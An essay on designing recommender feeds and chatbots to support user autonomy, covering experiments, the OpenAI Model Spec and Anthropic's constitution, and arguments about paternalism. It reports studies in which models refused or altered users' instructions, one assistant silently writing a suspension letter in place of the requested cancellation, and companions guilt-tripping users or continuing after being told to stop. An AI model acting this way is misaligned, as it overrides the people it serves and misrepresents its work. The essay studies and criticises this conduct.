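Limits don't change what a feed shows, however. Marek could watch 22 minutes less each evening and still see only motorcycles. People who join an experiment on phone use may also be keener to cut down than most, so the 78 per cent may not apply to phone users in general.

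### Variety and less hostile politics

Brown acknowledges that controls can work against self-understanding. If House had been able to specify every playlist in advance, she would probably never have asked for the one that made her think. Brown suggests asking users questions that reveal what the system has detected, such as whether someone who often engages with content popular in some group would like more of it. Some people who tried the controls in *PILOT* wanted the algorithm to depart from their choices a little, and one liked the idea of "maybe 10% of the algorithm not really listening to me".

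A company can provide this by reserving some places in the feed for items the system would not have selected from the user's profile. These items also give the system data it lacks, such as whether Marek would watch a carburettor tutorial to the end. This requires no effort from him, but he may enjoy the feed less.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit, suggests that supportive design can worsen people's experience of a feed. One of its five rankings added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources, which made up as much as 15 per cent of the feed. It reduced hostility between the parties by 0.044 standard deviations, slightly more than any other ranking, but lowered people's ratings of their experience by 0.068. A ranking that replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans lowered ratings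 by almost as much. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may have upset people, or that the new posts may have displaced ones they valued. The extra news did not measurably improve people's knowledge of the news. The main outcomes did not include whether anyone found a new interest, which matters more for someone like Marek.

A different approach is to show people less hostility without trying to change their interests. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X with 1,256 American partisans during the 2024 presidential campaign, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the experiment the following year as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which scored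 political posts on eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these counted as polarising.

After three days with unchanged feeds, the researchers ran two experiments for a week, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed polarising posts far down the feed, and participants became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the other, with 529 people, the extension added polarising posts, and participants became 2.48 degrees colder. People who saw fewer polarising posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, though this did not last beyond the experiment. The 2024 version reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts.

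About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience. That makes the finding more credible, since they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But it also means the new ranking didn't help them examine anything. Their feelings towards the other party shifted because someone else had chosen what to rank lower, as happens with an engagement ranking. If Marek had asked for a calmer feed, the same change would help him act on his own preference. Without his request, it is better described as a less harmful environment, which may be worth having for other reasons.

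### Letting someone else do the ranking

Third-party ranking, often called middleware, takes the choice of formula away from the platform. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has proposed a market of outside services that users could connect to their accounts. Marek might pick a filter run by a group of universities or by choirs. A service that earned nothing from his viewing time would have less reason to prolong it.

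Parts of this market exist. According to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people can now choose among tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge also showed that outsiders can re-rank a feed for months. Its extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items from each platform, then reordered, removed or added posts before the user saw them. But it worked only in desktop browsers, and most people use social media on their phones.

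Schuster and Lazar doubt that middleware would change much if it worked like existing feeds. It would need huge amounts of behavioural data, which platforms have no incentive to share with a competitor, and it could learn to manipulate preferences just as platforms do. Schuster and Lazar think language models remove much of the need for this data, because a model can match posts to a person's stated values without a record of what millions of others clicked on. Users would still have to find a ranking they trusted among thousands, and most would need a recommendation.

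If outside services could help Marek well, the video company might owe him less. It could meet part of its duty by giving those services access to its clips and letting him switch, without designing any of the help itself.

### When hardly anyone uses the controls

Users must switch on most of these tools themselves, and few do. Cunningham and colleagues report that at most a few per cent of users use ranking controls, though prompting can raise this as much as tenfold. If 2 per cent adjusted a setting unprompted, a tenfold rise would still leave 80 per cent with the default.

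People leave controls alone for different reasons. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that many YouTube users did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Others avoid controls because they are unsure what the controls do or fear that the effects are permanent. Buttons like "Not interested" also work only after the user has seen the unwanted video. Some people are content with their recommendations.

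Users' inaction excuses the company only if they are content with their current settings. A company that doesn't tell users about a control has failed them, even if nobody ever asks about it. To find out why people leave a control alone, a company could show a random group what the control does and let them try it. If many of them changed the setting and kept the change for months, their earlier inaction was not a sign of contentment. The take-up of time limits in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment suggests that people can respond very differently to a clear offer of something they want than to a button three menus deep.

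Whether an unused control fulfils a duty also depends on the duty. If the company owes Marek information about how his feed has changed, it can provide a record, make sure he knows about it and let him decide whether to read it. The company must do more if it has a general duty to promote users' autonomy. Anyone serious about a goal checks whether their methods are working, so a company can't claim to be promoting autonomy by maintaining a settings page if its own logs show that 98 per cent of users never open it.

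For most people, then, much of the support has to come from the default settings. The default feed could give real weight to what users say is worth their time and include a stopping point that anyone could switch off. The evidence is mixed on whether such changes reduce viewing time, as companies may object. The rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 on X. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and begun to rise. A one-week test would have counted against the change. These examples concern quality and hostility, though, and a default that helped people leave earlier would presumably reduce viewing time more.

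### Attention as a skill

Even if the default worked perfectly and the feed showed Marek exactly what he would choose on reflection, including his sister's posts whenever she was having a hard time, Schuster and Lazar think something would still be missing. They regard paying attention well as a moral skill, which means attending to the right things, to the right degree, in the right way and for the right reasons. Good friends care about each other, and so they notice when one of them is depressed. If Marek thinks of his sister only when an app shows him her posts, he will forget her when it stops.

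Skills also need practice. Drivers who rely on an automatic transmission get worse at changing gear, and people who supervise a reliable automated system tend to stop watching it closely enough to catch its mistakes. Schuster and Lazar expect the same of people who let a feed direct their attention for hours a day. A better feed could make this worse, because Marek would have less reason to check it. Choosing the right settings in January would not help much if he never thought about them again.

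Schuster and Lazar acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. It comes largely from other kinds of automation and from correlations between media multitasking and distraction, and nobody has shown that recommendations weaken people's ability to notice what matters. The argument also gives less reason to worry about entertainment than about friendship. If a man lets an app choose his motorcycle clips, it matters little if he becomes bad at choosing them himself. Schuster and Lazar also accept that someone who follows a friend online because they care about her, and who would notice if her posts stopped, is using the feed as an aid.

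If they are right, though, a good default and a page of settings are not enough, because neither gives Marek a regular reason to think about what deserves his attention. The monthly prompt would give him one, and at two minutes a time it would take 24 minutes a year, less than he spends on the feed in one evening. But it would help only if he considered the question, and he would probably learn to dismiss a daily prompt.

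## Supportive design in chatbots

A monthly prompt in a feed may reach Marek on a day when he doesn't care about the question. A chatbot can ask when he has already raised the subject, and can follow up on his answer. This makes chatbots better suited than feeds to helping people examine what they want, though a chatbot can also steer people while appearing to help.

### Reflective assistance

Reflective assistance means helping someone find out what they value instead of giving them a verdict. Another invented user, Ilse, has lived with Tom for six years. One night she tells a chatbot that Tom has accepted a job in another city without asking her, and that she thinks she should leave him.

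A chatbot could agree with her: "He planned your future without you. Anyone would want to leave after that." It could decide for her: "Don't leave over this. Tell him tonight that you'll move if he promises to consult you in future." Or it could help her think: "That's a big decision to be left out of. Do you mind the move itself, or mainly that he didn't ask? If he turned the job down tomorrow, would you want to stay?"

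If the chatbot agrees with Ilse, it treats a thought she had on a bad night as settled and gives her nothing to test it against. The advice to move may be good, but whether she should depends on how much she values her work, her friends and Tom, which the chatbot doesn't know. If she follows it, she acts on priorities the chatbot supplied. The questions separate two complaints that call for different responses. If Ilse minds the move, she and Tom could look for another arrangement. If she minds being left out, turning down the job won't solve the problem, and she may have a good reason to leave.

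Questions can steer people too. A chatbot that asked Ilse only about her happiest memories of Tom would in effect be arguing that she should stay. One way to check for this is to see whether the chatbot's advice changes with her answers, since questions that make no difference to the advice are only for show.

A chatbot can offer reflective assistance and still share facts and opinions. It can explain what would happen to a joint lease. If Ilse asks for its view, it can give one and explain what it has assumed about her priorities. If she writes that Tom hits her, it should tell her plainly that she may be in danger and where to get help, rather than ask open questions about her values.

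Some people already get this kind of help. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions and identified several ways chatbots give emotional support, including reflective prompting, validation and companionship. Mental health chatbots typically use reflective prompts within structured exercises. A general assistant has no such structure, so it has to work out from the conversation whether a question would help.

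### Changing direction after a long conversation

To ask Marek good questions, a chatbot needs to remember something about him. If he mentioned in March that he hoped to sing a solo at Christmas, it can bring that up in October when he talks about leaving the choir. But people change their minds, and a chatbot's picture of who they were can then hinder them. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for when an assistant lets its accumulated understanding of a user override the user's current instruction without the user's permission.

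Yang tested six language models with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex. Over ten rounds, the executive and the model discussed whether the decision was right. The executive then asked for a document that went against the direction of the discussion, such as an offer to reinstate Alex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the document in only 4 of 45 runs, usually because it first asked the executive to explain or reconsider. GPT-5.5 produced it in all 45. The earlier conversation made the difference, since five of the models complied all 130 times when Yang gave them the same requests without it.

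Some models complied but changed the content. Of the 197 documents they produced, 71 contained changes that nobody had requested, most often an added apology or a more conciliatory tone. In a second scenario, a founder talked through a plan to take a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses provided an email announcing that decision, while 45 withheld the email and 36 announced a pause or delay instead.

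Yang tested how such responses affect people in an experiment with 360 American adults. Each managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and used an AI assistant to write a letter urging others to invest. When a leading investor pulled out, the participants chose to withdraw too, and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. Its reply followed one of six scripts.

| The assistant's response | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a letter suspending the investment | Preferred suspension at the end |
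|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88% | 0% | 43% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the user's earlier reasons | 47% | 0% | 65% |
| Questioned the decision without citing them | 55% | 0% | 57% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view first | 61% | 0% | 57% |
| Openly opposed writing the letter straight away | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without pointing out the change | 12% | 75% | 70% |

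The last row is the most worrying. Forty-five of the 60 people in that group sent a letter that kept the investment open, and 11 of those 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. People in this group were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision than those whose assistant had complied, so many apparently didn't notice that it had decided for them.

When the assistant objected openly or asked permission to give its view, every letter people sent followed their instruction, but far fewer people sent one. That isn't necessarily a bad result, since 43 per cent of people with a compliant assistant ended up preferring suspension, and some of those who held back may have been glad of the pause. The scenario has no right answer against which to judge their choices, and nobody had real money at stake. The assistant also didn't supply a draft straight away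 in these four groups, so the extra step may explain part of the drop.

Yang concludes that a permissible current instruction should take priority over an earlier picture of the user, and that an assistant should tell the user, outside the document, about any important departure from the instruction. Because asking first has drawbacks, Yang would reserve it for decisions with high enough stakes. Suppose Ilse asks for a break-up message after weeks of telling the chatbot how much she loves Tom. The chatbot could reasonably ask once whether something has changed. If she confirms the request, it should write the message, and it must not change "I'm leaving" to "I need some space".

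Cases where the user asked for resistance are different. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn and so told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has covered a similar case since October 2026. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which a user who has told ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse asks for a chocolate fondant. Under the Spec, ChatGPT should check that the user wants to make an exception before placing the order. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without asking.

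Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that people should be able to bind themselves more tightly than this. The screen-time experiment gives his objection some support, since most participants chose limits they could not easily override. A rule that Marek can cancel with one sentence at eleven at night will stop an order he places without thinking, but not one he has talked himself into.

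### Warmth without guilt

A companion chatbot that seems hurt when its user leaves makes it harder for the user to think clearly about whether to stay. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) examined how teenagers describe their relationships with companion chatbots. They gathered posts from 260 Reddit communities, used a language model to select those that people aged 13 to 17 had probably written, and analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Nobody verified the writers' ages, and people who post about their companions may be more attached to them than most users are. The study therefore shows what kinds of trouble users report, but not how common each is.

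One user knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Another user's character acted upset whenever the user said they would be away. A label identifying the companion as software wouldn't have helped the first user, who already knew that. Namvarpour and colleagues instead propose limits on how the companion behaves. It can be warm, but it should not express jealousy or distress when someone leaves, or imply that it has needs the user must meet.

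In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suggest replies that would follow such limits. When a user is going out, the companion could tell them to enjoy their time with friends. If the user worries about leaving it alone, it could reply that it doesn't experience distress when offline. Knox and colleagues make an exception for designers who believe that their system has moral status, since the reply about distress might then be false.

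To encourage human relationships, a chatbot has to do more than say a cheerful goodbye. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one user practised romantic conversations with a companion and gained the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another found that the chatbot supplied most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. A supportive chatbot would aim to work more like the first companion, for example by helping Marek plan a call to his sister and asking the next day how it went. But advice to talk to friends or family is little use to someone who has nobody to call. Some teenagers had turned to chatbots because their parents were unavailable or their friends didn't know how to respond.

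Breaks raise a similar problem. One person used a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Some laws require chatbots to remind users to take breaks, but these reminders are easy to dismiss. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that chatbots let conversations end naturally instead of continually giving users reasons to stay. They also propose a pause function that stops new messages, so that someone can take a fortnight off without losing their chat history.

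Some of these users needed something more basic than support. One told a chatbot that they were underage, and it continued using sexual language. Another told a chatbot to stop, and it replied that it would carry on. Operators have a reason to fix this even without a positive duty to users, because a chatbot that continues after a user refuses is interfering with them.

### Control over memory

Users complained about companions forgetting too much and about how much data companies might keep. One user kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten. Another thought they had only hidden a conversation, then found most of their older chats missing. A ChatGPT user worried that the company might keep their data even with chat history switched off.

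Namvarpour and colleagues propose that users should be able to inspect, correct, delete and export what a companion chatbot remembers. They would build these controls into a "companion harness", a layer of software around the language model. The harness would store the memories, choose which ones to pass to the model for each reply, and record why it had kept them. If a user deleted a memory, the harness would stop passing it to the model instead of relying on the model to ignore it. The harness could also check a reply for guilt-tripping or unwanted sexual content before the user saw it.

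Letting a user see what a chatbot has inferred about him would help him revise it. Suppose he opens a list of these inferences and finds "dislikes choral singing", based on one remark in November. He could delete it, correct it or decide that it is true. Seeing it written down might itself make him wonder whether he does dislike choral singing.

Control over memory has risks, though. Knox and colleagues worry that people who can restore a companion to an earlier state will rewind it to before an argument instead of learning to make up. Designers therefore have a reason to treat rewinding a relationship differently from deleting a fact, and perhaps to make rewinding harder. Namvarpour and colleagues add that a stronger sense of ownership might increase attachment or make a loss feel more personal.

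Data portability, the ability to take one's data to another service, helps only partly, because a companion's manner depends on the underlying model as well as its memories, and the user can't export the model. Some users had already copied old conversations into new accounts. One said they could recreate a character on another service, but it wouldn't feel like the same companion. Portability would still let Ilse keep a record of what she had worked out about Tom, or spare her from explaining it again elsewhere.

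### Endings and closures

Human friendships often fade when people move away, quarrel or develop other interests. A companion chatbot can carry on indefinitely, which Knox and colleagues call the absence of natural endpoints. They quote a Replika user who realised that the companion's existence depended on their account, and then worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk to it. The user did not plan to stop, and had come to feel responsible for making sure the companion could go on without them.

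Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could make a companion more independent over time, or end its story. They compare two endings for the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s. Neglected pets died, which upset the children who owned them. But some pets that were cared for well grew up, found a partner and left.

The comparison shows that it matters how an ending is handled, but a companion chatbot is harder to retire. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that users who have bonded with one might object strongly to a programmed departure. Some of their ideas are also hard to reconcile with honesty about simulated feeling. If a companion tells Ilse that it now wishes to rest, she may believe more strongly that it has wishes. A fictional ending is better suited to users who knowingly chose a story. For a chatbot sold as a coach, a review after three months would be simpler. Marek could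 check whether he had met his goal and stop if he had.

Other relationships end because the company withdraws the product. Owners of Sony's robot dogs held mourning ceremonies after the company stopped repairing them. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's standard menu, and some users mourned it. OpenAI later restored it for paying customers. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection experienced the update as an unwanted breakup. Another user described having a panic attack after waking to find a site temporarily unavailable.

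Knox and colleagues mention insurance that would pay to keep servers running, and contracts that would require a failing company to release its code. A small company would find these hard to arrange, and code is little use to a user who can't run the model. Advance notice, an exportable history and help with finding an alternative cost much less. They would also help when a company closes its service to one group of users. In many posts about age restrictions, the writers accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing emotional and creative uses too. One had used an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor.

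### What OpenAI and Anthropic aim for

OpenAI's stated aims now include something close to reflective assistance. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its guidance around five values, including human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Strengthening people's abilities goes beyond non-interference.

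Mowshowitz quotes passages from the Model Spec on what this means in a conversation. A model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. Someone about to send an angry email might regret it, so the model can point that out. But it should not act on its guess about what the user would eventually choose as if the user had already chosen it. By that standard, the assistant that secretly suspended the investment in Yang's experiment was clearly wrong to do so.

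The rules on memory follow the same idea. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that when a user compares job offers, the model may draw on a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption clear and lets them correct it. The model should also protect private information. Clubic reports that if a user has confided that she is pregnant and wants to ask colleagues to change restaurants, the message should mention only dietary restrictions.

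The provisions on human agency are defaults, so they guarantee less than a fixed rule would. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Ilse's case is difficult because a question that helps her think one evening could be an irritating evasion on another.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies a test that resembles Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts of autonomy. Claude should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, and reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for computer code, for example, may not want a lesson in programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

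Published tests of whether models follow such documents mostly predate the current versions. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 per cent on an earlier Anthropic constitution, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation and on giving regulated advice. These averages cover many kinds of behaviour, so a model could score well overall and still handle Ilse badly. OpenAI describes its own test on its Alignment Blog. Researchers wrote the prompts and marking guides with help from models such as GPT-5, then checked them by hand.

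Yang's results are more relevant, although the models in that study also predate the October Model Spec. GPT-5.5 produced every document about Alex and gave its opinion only when the executive invited it afterwards, each time basing it on their conversation. But in the scenario about taking a company public, GPT-5.4 changed the founder's decision in 13 of 15 runs and withheld the email in the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld the email in all 15. A model trained to consider what people would endorse on reflection might be more inclined to hold them to what they said before, but Yang did not test that explanation.

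CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI accepts its current models don't yet fully reflect its updated guidelines. Even full compliance would show only that the models behave as OpenAI intends. Researchers would still need to study users to find out whether they become better at choosing for themselves.

### Whether support works and whether people want it

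Much of the case for supportive chatbots rests on plausible design ideas. Knox and colleagues present theirs as hypotheses. Namvarpour and colleagues call for experiments comparing a companion with and without a harness, user-controlled memory with platform-controlled memory, and neutral farewells with ones that pressure the user. Existing experiments test some related measures.

The clearest evidence for friction comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which Yang cites. In this experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept an AI's advice, for instance by having them decide for themselves first. These reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Overreliance here meant accepting wrong answers in a short task,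 which is quite different from depending on an AI companion for comfort.

In a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, colder models led to less attachment and no worse emotional health. The trial is the closest thing to a test of limits on simulated feeling, but it can't show whether a companion that stayed warm and only stopped pleading would have the same effect.

None of these experiments compared a chatbot that asks reflective questions with one that gives verdicts. It isn't obvious that Ilse would rely less on the one that asks questions. She might return to it more, because it listens patiently, asks good questions and is available at midnight. A useful trial would follow people for several months, then assess how they handled a quarrel without the chatbot, whether their use matched what they had wanted at the start, and whether they had kept up with friends.

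People often dislike support they didn't ask for. Yang collected 118 public reports of how AI systems handled users' histories and intentions, many of them complaints. One user asked for a last image prompt. The assistant refused, listed the day's earlier "final" attempts and told the user they were procrastinating. Another assistant cited a user's earlier remark about sleeping badly as a reason to refuse an unrelated technical request. Safeguards imposed from outside can also drive people away. A user in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection left a platform after it put them in a restricted mode and asked for a face scan.

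Asking permission helps, but only partly. In Yang's experiment, 37 of the 61 people whose assistant offered its view chose to hear it. But people in this group still felt more questioned than those whose assistant had simply written the letter.

The company also has a commercial problem. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering replies more highly, so if Marek finds one chatbot's questions tiresome, he can move to a rival that agrees with him. The company could reduce that risk by letting him choose, at the start of a conversation, whether he wants help thinking, a direct opinion or just a listener. On a bad night he would probably choose the listener, and a chatbot that questioned him anyway would be ignoring his choice.

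## When support becomes paternalism

In January, Marek wanted to sing. By December, he wants a motorcycle to restore, one more clip and an early night. A company that ranks by engagement serves whichever of these wants produces viewing time. A company that tries to support him has to choose which ones to encourage. It might decide to remind him to go to bed, make the next clip harder to reach, and prompt him to sing but not to work on motorcycles.

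This gives the company more power over Marek. It already controlled what he saw, and now it also judges which of his wants count. His protests also protect him less, because if he complains about the obstacle at midnight, the company can attribute the complaint to the impulse it is helping him resist. A company that only wanted his viewing time would have no reason to argue with him about what he really wants. A defender of support can reply that no feed serves every want equally, since engagement ranking favours the wants that keep people watching. That is true, but the company can still dismiss Marek's complaint in this way.

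The objection does not apply to all support. If Marek asks for a reminder at eleven and gets one, nobody has overridden him. For harder cases, *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) distinguishes means paternalists from ends paternalists. A means paternalist steers people towards ends they already have, as when the app stops the feed early because Marek wants to sleep. An ends paternalist steers them towards ends that someone else considers better, as when the app promotes choirs because its designers think singing is a better hobby than mechanics. Most proposals for support aim at means paternalism, and critics fear that they will turn into ends paternalism.

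### Speaking for the "real" Marek

Berlin described such a slide in politics, beginning with the harmless wish to be one's own master. People notice that they can be slaves to their passions as well as to other people, so they picture a rational self that ought to rule an impulsive one. Then a party, a church or a state claims to speak for the rational self. It can then coerce people and call the result freedom, because their "real" selves have supposedly chosen what they are resisting.

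Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justified, but he objected to the claim that they have therefore chosen the coercion. He called this a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what a person would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses. He added in a note that a gain in some other good may make up for a loss of liberty, but that the loss remains.

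A company could use Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires to divide a user into two selves. Suppose Marek sets a time limit on Sunday and the app holds him to it on Tuesday night. The company is enforcing his own choice, but it is still restricting him on Tuesday and should say so. Now suppose the company infers from his January logs that he is a singer at heart and shows him fewer motorcycle clips. It is then serving a version of Marek that it made up, instead of the man who uses the app.

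The warning applies less to companies than to states, because companies have no police or prisons and Marek can delete an app. But it still applies somewhat, particularly to a chatbot he has confided in for a year. Berlin also noticed that people who defend negative liberty can do the same thing, by deciding which "real" self others must leave alone. A company does this when it defends an endless feed as what its users really want.

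### Whether the operator can know what is good for someone

Anyone who wants to correct bad choices needs a standard for which choices are bad. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* used the preferences people would have if they made no errors in reasoning. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that this standard conflicts with behavioural economics' own finding that people don't have a stable ranking of their options. It can also be controversial what counts as an error. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. Whether the higher payment serves their ends depends on how much they may reasonably discount their old age, which experts dispute.

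The difficulty is worse in some cases than in others. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes three kinds of nudge. The first helps people get what they already clearly wanted, and the second helps them with self-control. The third either creates the preference by which people later judge the nudge or leads to one of several outcomes they would be content with. A search box that finds the choir's rehearsal recordings belongs in the first group, Marek's time limit in the second, and turning him into a singer or a mechanic in the third. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, concede that for life-changing decisions, asking whether people would judge themselves better off gives no single answer, because they might be happy either way.

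So the operator's ignorance is a good reason to keep support narrow. The operator can help Marek with a recording or a bedtime based on what he has told it. If he could come to be content with either of two lives, it can give him information but has no basis for choosing between them.

An AI system should also sound as uncertain as it is. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but they warn that a system that always appears certain becomes an authority. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes software that infers people's motives from what they do on their devices, acknowledges that AI often phrases subjective judgements authoritatively, and suggests letting people edit what the software proposes. For example, instead of telling Marek that he is avoiding his sister, a chatbot could mention that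 he has talked about her less since June and ask whether he minds. That would leave him room to explain that she spent the summer abroad.

### Whether it has any standing to judge

A stranger on a train might guess correctly that Ilse should leave Tom, and it would still be none of the stranger's business. A friend may say so because of their history together, and a counsellor because Ilse asked. The company behind a chatbot has no such history, and it earns money from her reaction. Laukkonen and colleagues list individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates for defining what flourishing is, and leave the matter open. (Several of them are affiliated with Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, which are among the candidates.)

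Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish consented guidance, in which a person authorises a system to help bring their actions into line with their own higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, in which somebody else defines or enforces the goals. They would also let people who prefer a system that simply follows instructions have one. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which argues that chatbots should act as fiduciaries, likewise describes the fiduciary as an adviser and not a moral authority.

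This is a good answer wherever someone has asked for help. If Ilse asks a chatbot to correct her Italian, she authorises it to do that, but not to comment on Tom. But the answer doesn't cover default settings, which affect everyone who never opens the settings page and has authorised nothing. The company has to choose some default, but it can prefer defaults that reduce pressure on users, such as a stopping point after twenty clips, to defaults that push them towards a goal, such as a nightly clip promoting choirs.

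### Whether approval can be engineered

When people ask themselves what they really want, they rely on their self-image, which on Leuenberger's account AI companions help to form. If Marek reflects at length with the chatbot and decides that it is good for him, his approval proves little. This is the old regress about second-order desires, except that a company now influences the desires at every level.

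Pettigrew gives the example of someone who prefers to remain child-free until the government nudges them into adopting, and who then grows to love the child. They are now glad of the nudge, but only because it changed what they value. Pettigrew thinks even his before-and-after test goes wrong if each answer reflects only the person's values at that moment, so he combines it with his weighted compromise between a person's different selves. In his two example cases, he gives the present self three times the weight of the later one.

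| Choice | Value to the present self | Value to the later self who lives that life | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent adopts | 8 | 128 | 38 |
| Happy parent stays child-free | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Unhappy parent adopts | 128 | 12 | 99 |
| Unhappy parent stays child-free | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The unhappy parent would want to adopt beforehand and would still prefer parenthood afterwards, but would value life as a whole far less. The weighted totals rightly count against nudging this parent to adopt. They also favour nudging the happy parent, which is harder to accept. Because the happy parent's later self is so enthusiastic, adopting scores higher as long as that self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight. By the same reasoning, a company would pass the test if it could make people love its product enough, however little they wanted it before. Pettigrew lets people ignore a future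 self whose values are morally abhorrent, but that exception would hardly cover fondness for a chatbot.

No test of approval can remove the problem entirely, since Marek's parents and the choir also shaped the mind he reflects with. But he can reflect under influences that the company doesn't control. He could talk to his sister, spend a fortnight without the chatbot, or read a record of how his feed has changed. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk and colleagues call for tools that help people recognise patterns in their relationships with AI that they wouldn't endorse if they noticed them. An operator that wanted Marek's honest verdict would encourage him to do some of his reflecting away from the product, and would be suspicious of any reflective feature that made people use the product more.

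### Khader's criticism of relational autonomy

Support can also affect people unequally. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, the philosopher Serene Khader argues that constitutive accounts of autonomy, such as Oshana's, weaken oppressed people's protection against paternalism. These accounts define oppressed people as less autonomous than the people who dominate them. Under such accounts, coercion may even seem to increase oppressed people's autonomy if it gives them options they lacked.

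Khader adds that such accounts obscure what people lose through the change. In an example from the philosopher Uma Narayan, some women veil partly because they depend on income from a shrine, and the shrine's appeal depends on their visible purity. Reformers who closed the shrine could say they had widened the women's options, but the women would have lost their income and could have told the reformers so.

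Mackenzie has tried to answer the criticism by separating self-governance, which concerns a person's own deliberation and will, from self-determination, which includes their opportunities. A lack of opportunities would then not justify overriding someone's will. Khader replies that Mackenzie must also explain why self-governance should take priority when the two conflict, which is hard to do without admitting that self-governance is the core of autonomy after all.

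Khader is writing about oppression, and loneliness often isn't a result of oppression. But an operator could easily make the same mistake by treating the circumstances of people who are housebound, disabled or poor as proof that they can't choose freely. It would then question their attachment to a chatbot more than it would question a sociable lawyer's, and discount their answers. Khader doesn't object to the view that good conditions merely help people to reflect. That view justifies offering someone a record of their use or a list of local groups, but it gives the operator no reason to disbelieve them when they decline.

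### Present and future selves

Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas that arise within one person, and connect each with a basic psychological need. The conflict between present and future selves concerns competence, the experience of mastering something. Suppose that, before the trouble with Tom, Ilse decides to learn Italian so she can talk to his mother. Each evening she asks the chatbot to translate a message. A translation takes one minute, while trying it herself and getting corrections takes six. Over a hundred messages, the second method takes more than eight hours longer, but by summer she can hold a conversation at dinner.

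Ilse wants the translation tonight, but next summer she will wish she had practised. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a system could add friction, meaning small barriers that stop people from handing over a skill they want to keep. They ask how much the future should count against the present but don't propose a rate. They say a system could use evidence and argument to change someone's behaviour "if this is sought by the user". Ilse has said she wants to learn, so the chatbot may ask her to try first. But if Tom's mother is in hospital and needs an answer now, it should translate.

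The case would be harder if Ilse had never mentioned learning. A chatbot that made her practise would then be serving a future Ilse chosen by its designers. But a chatbot that always translated for her would also affect who she became. She might lose interest in Italian altogether and so never regret not having learned it.

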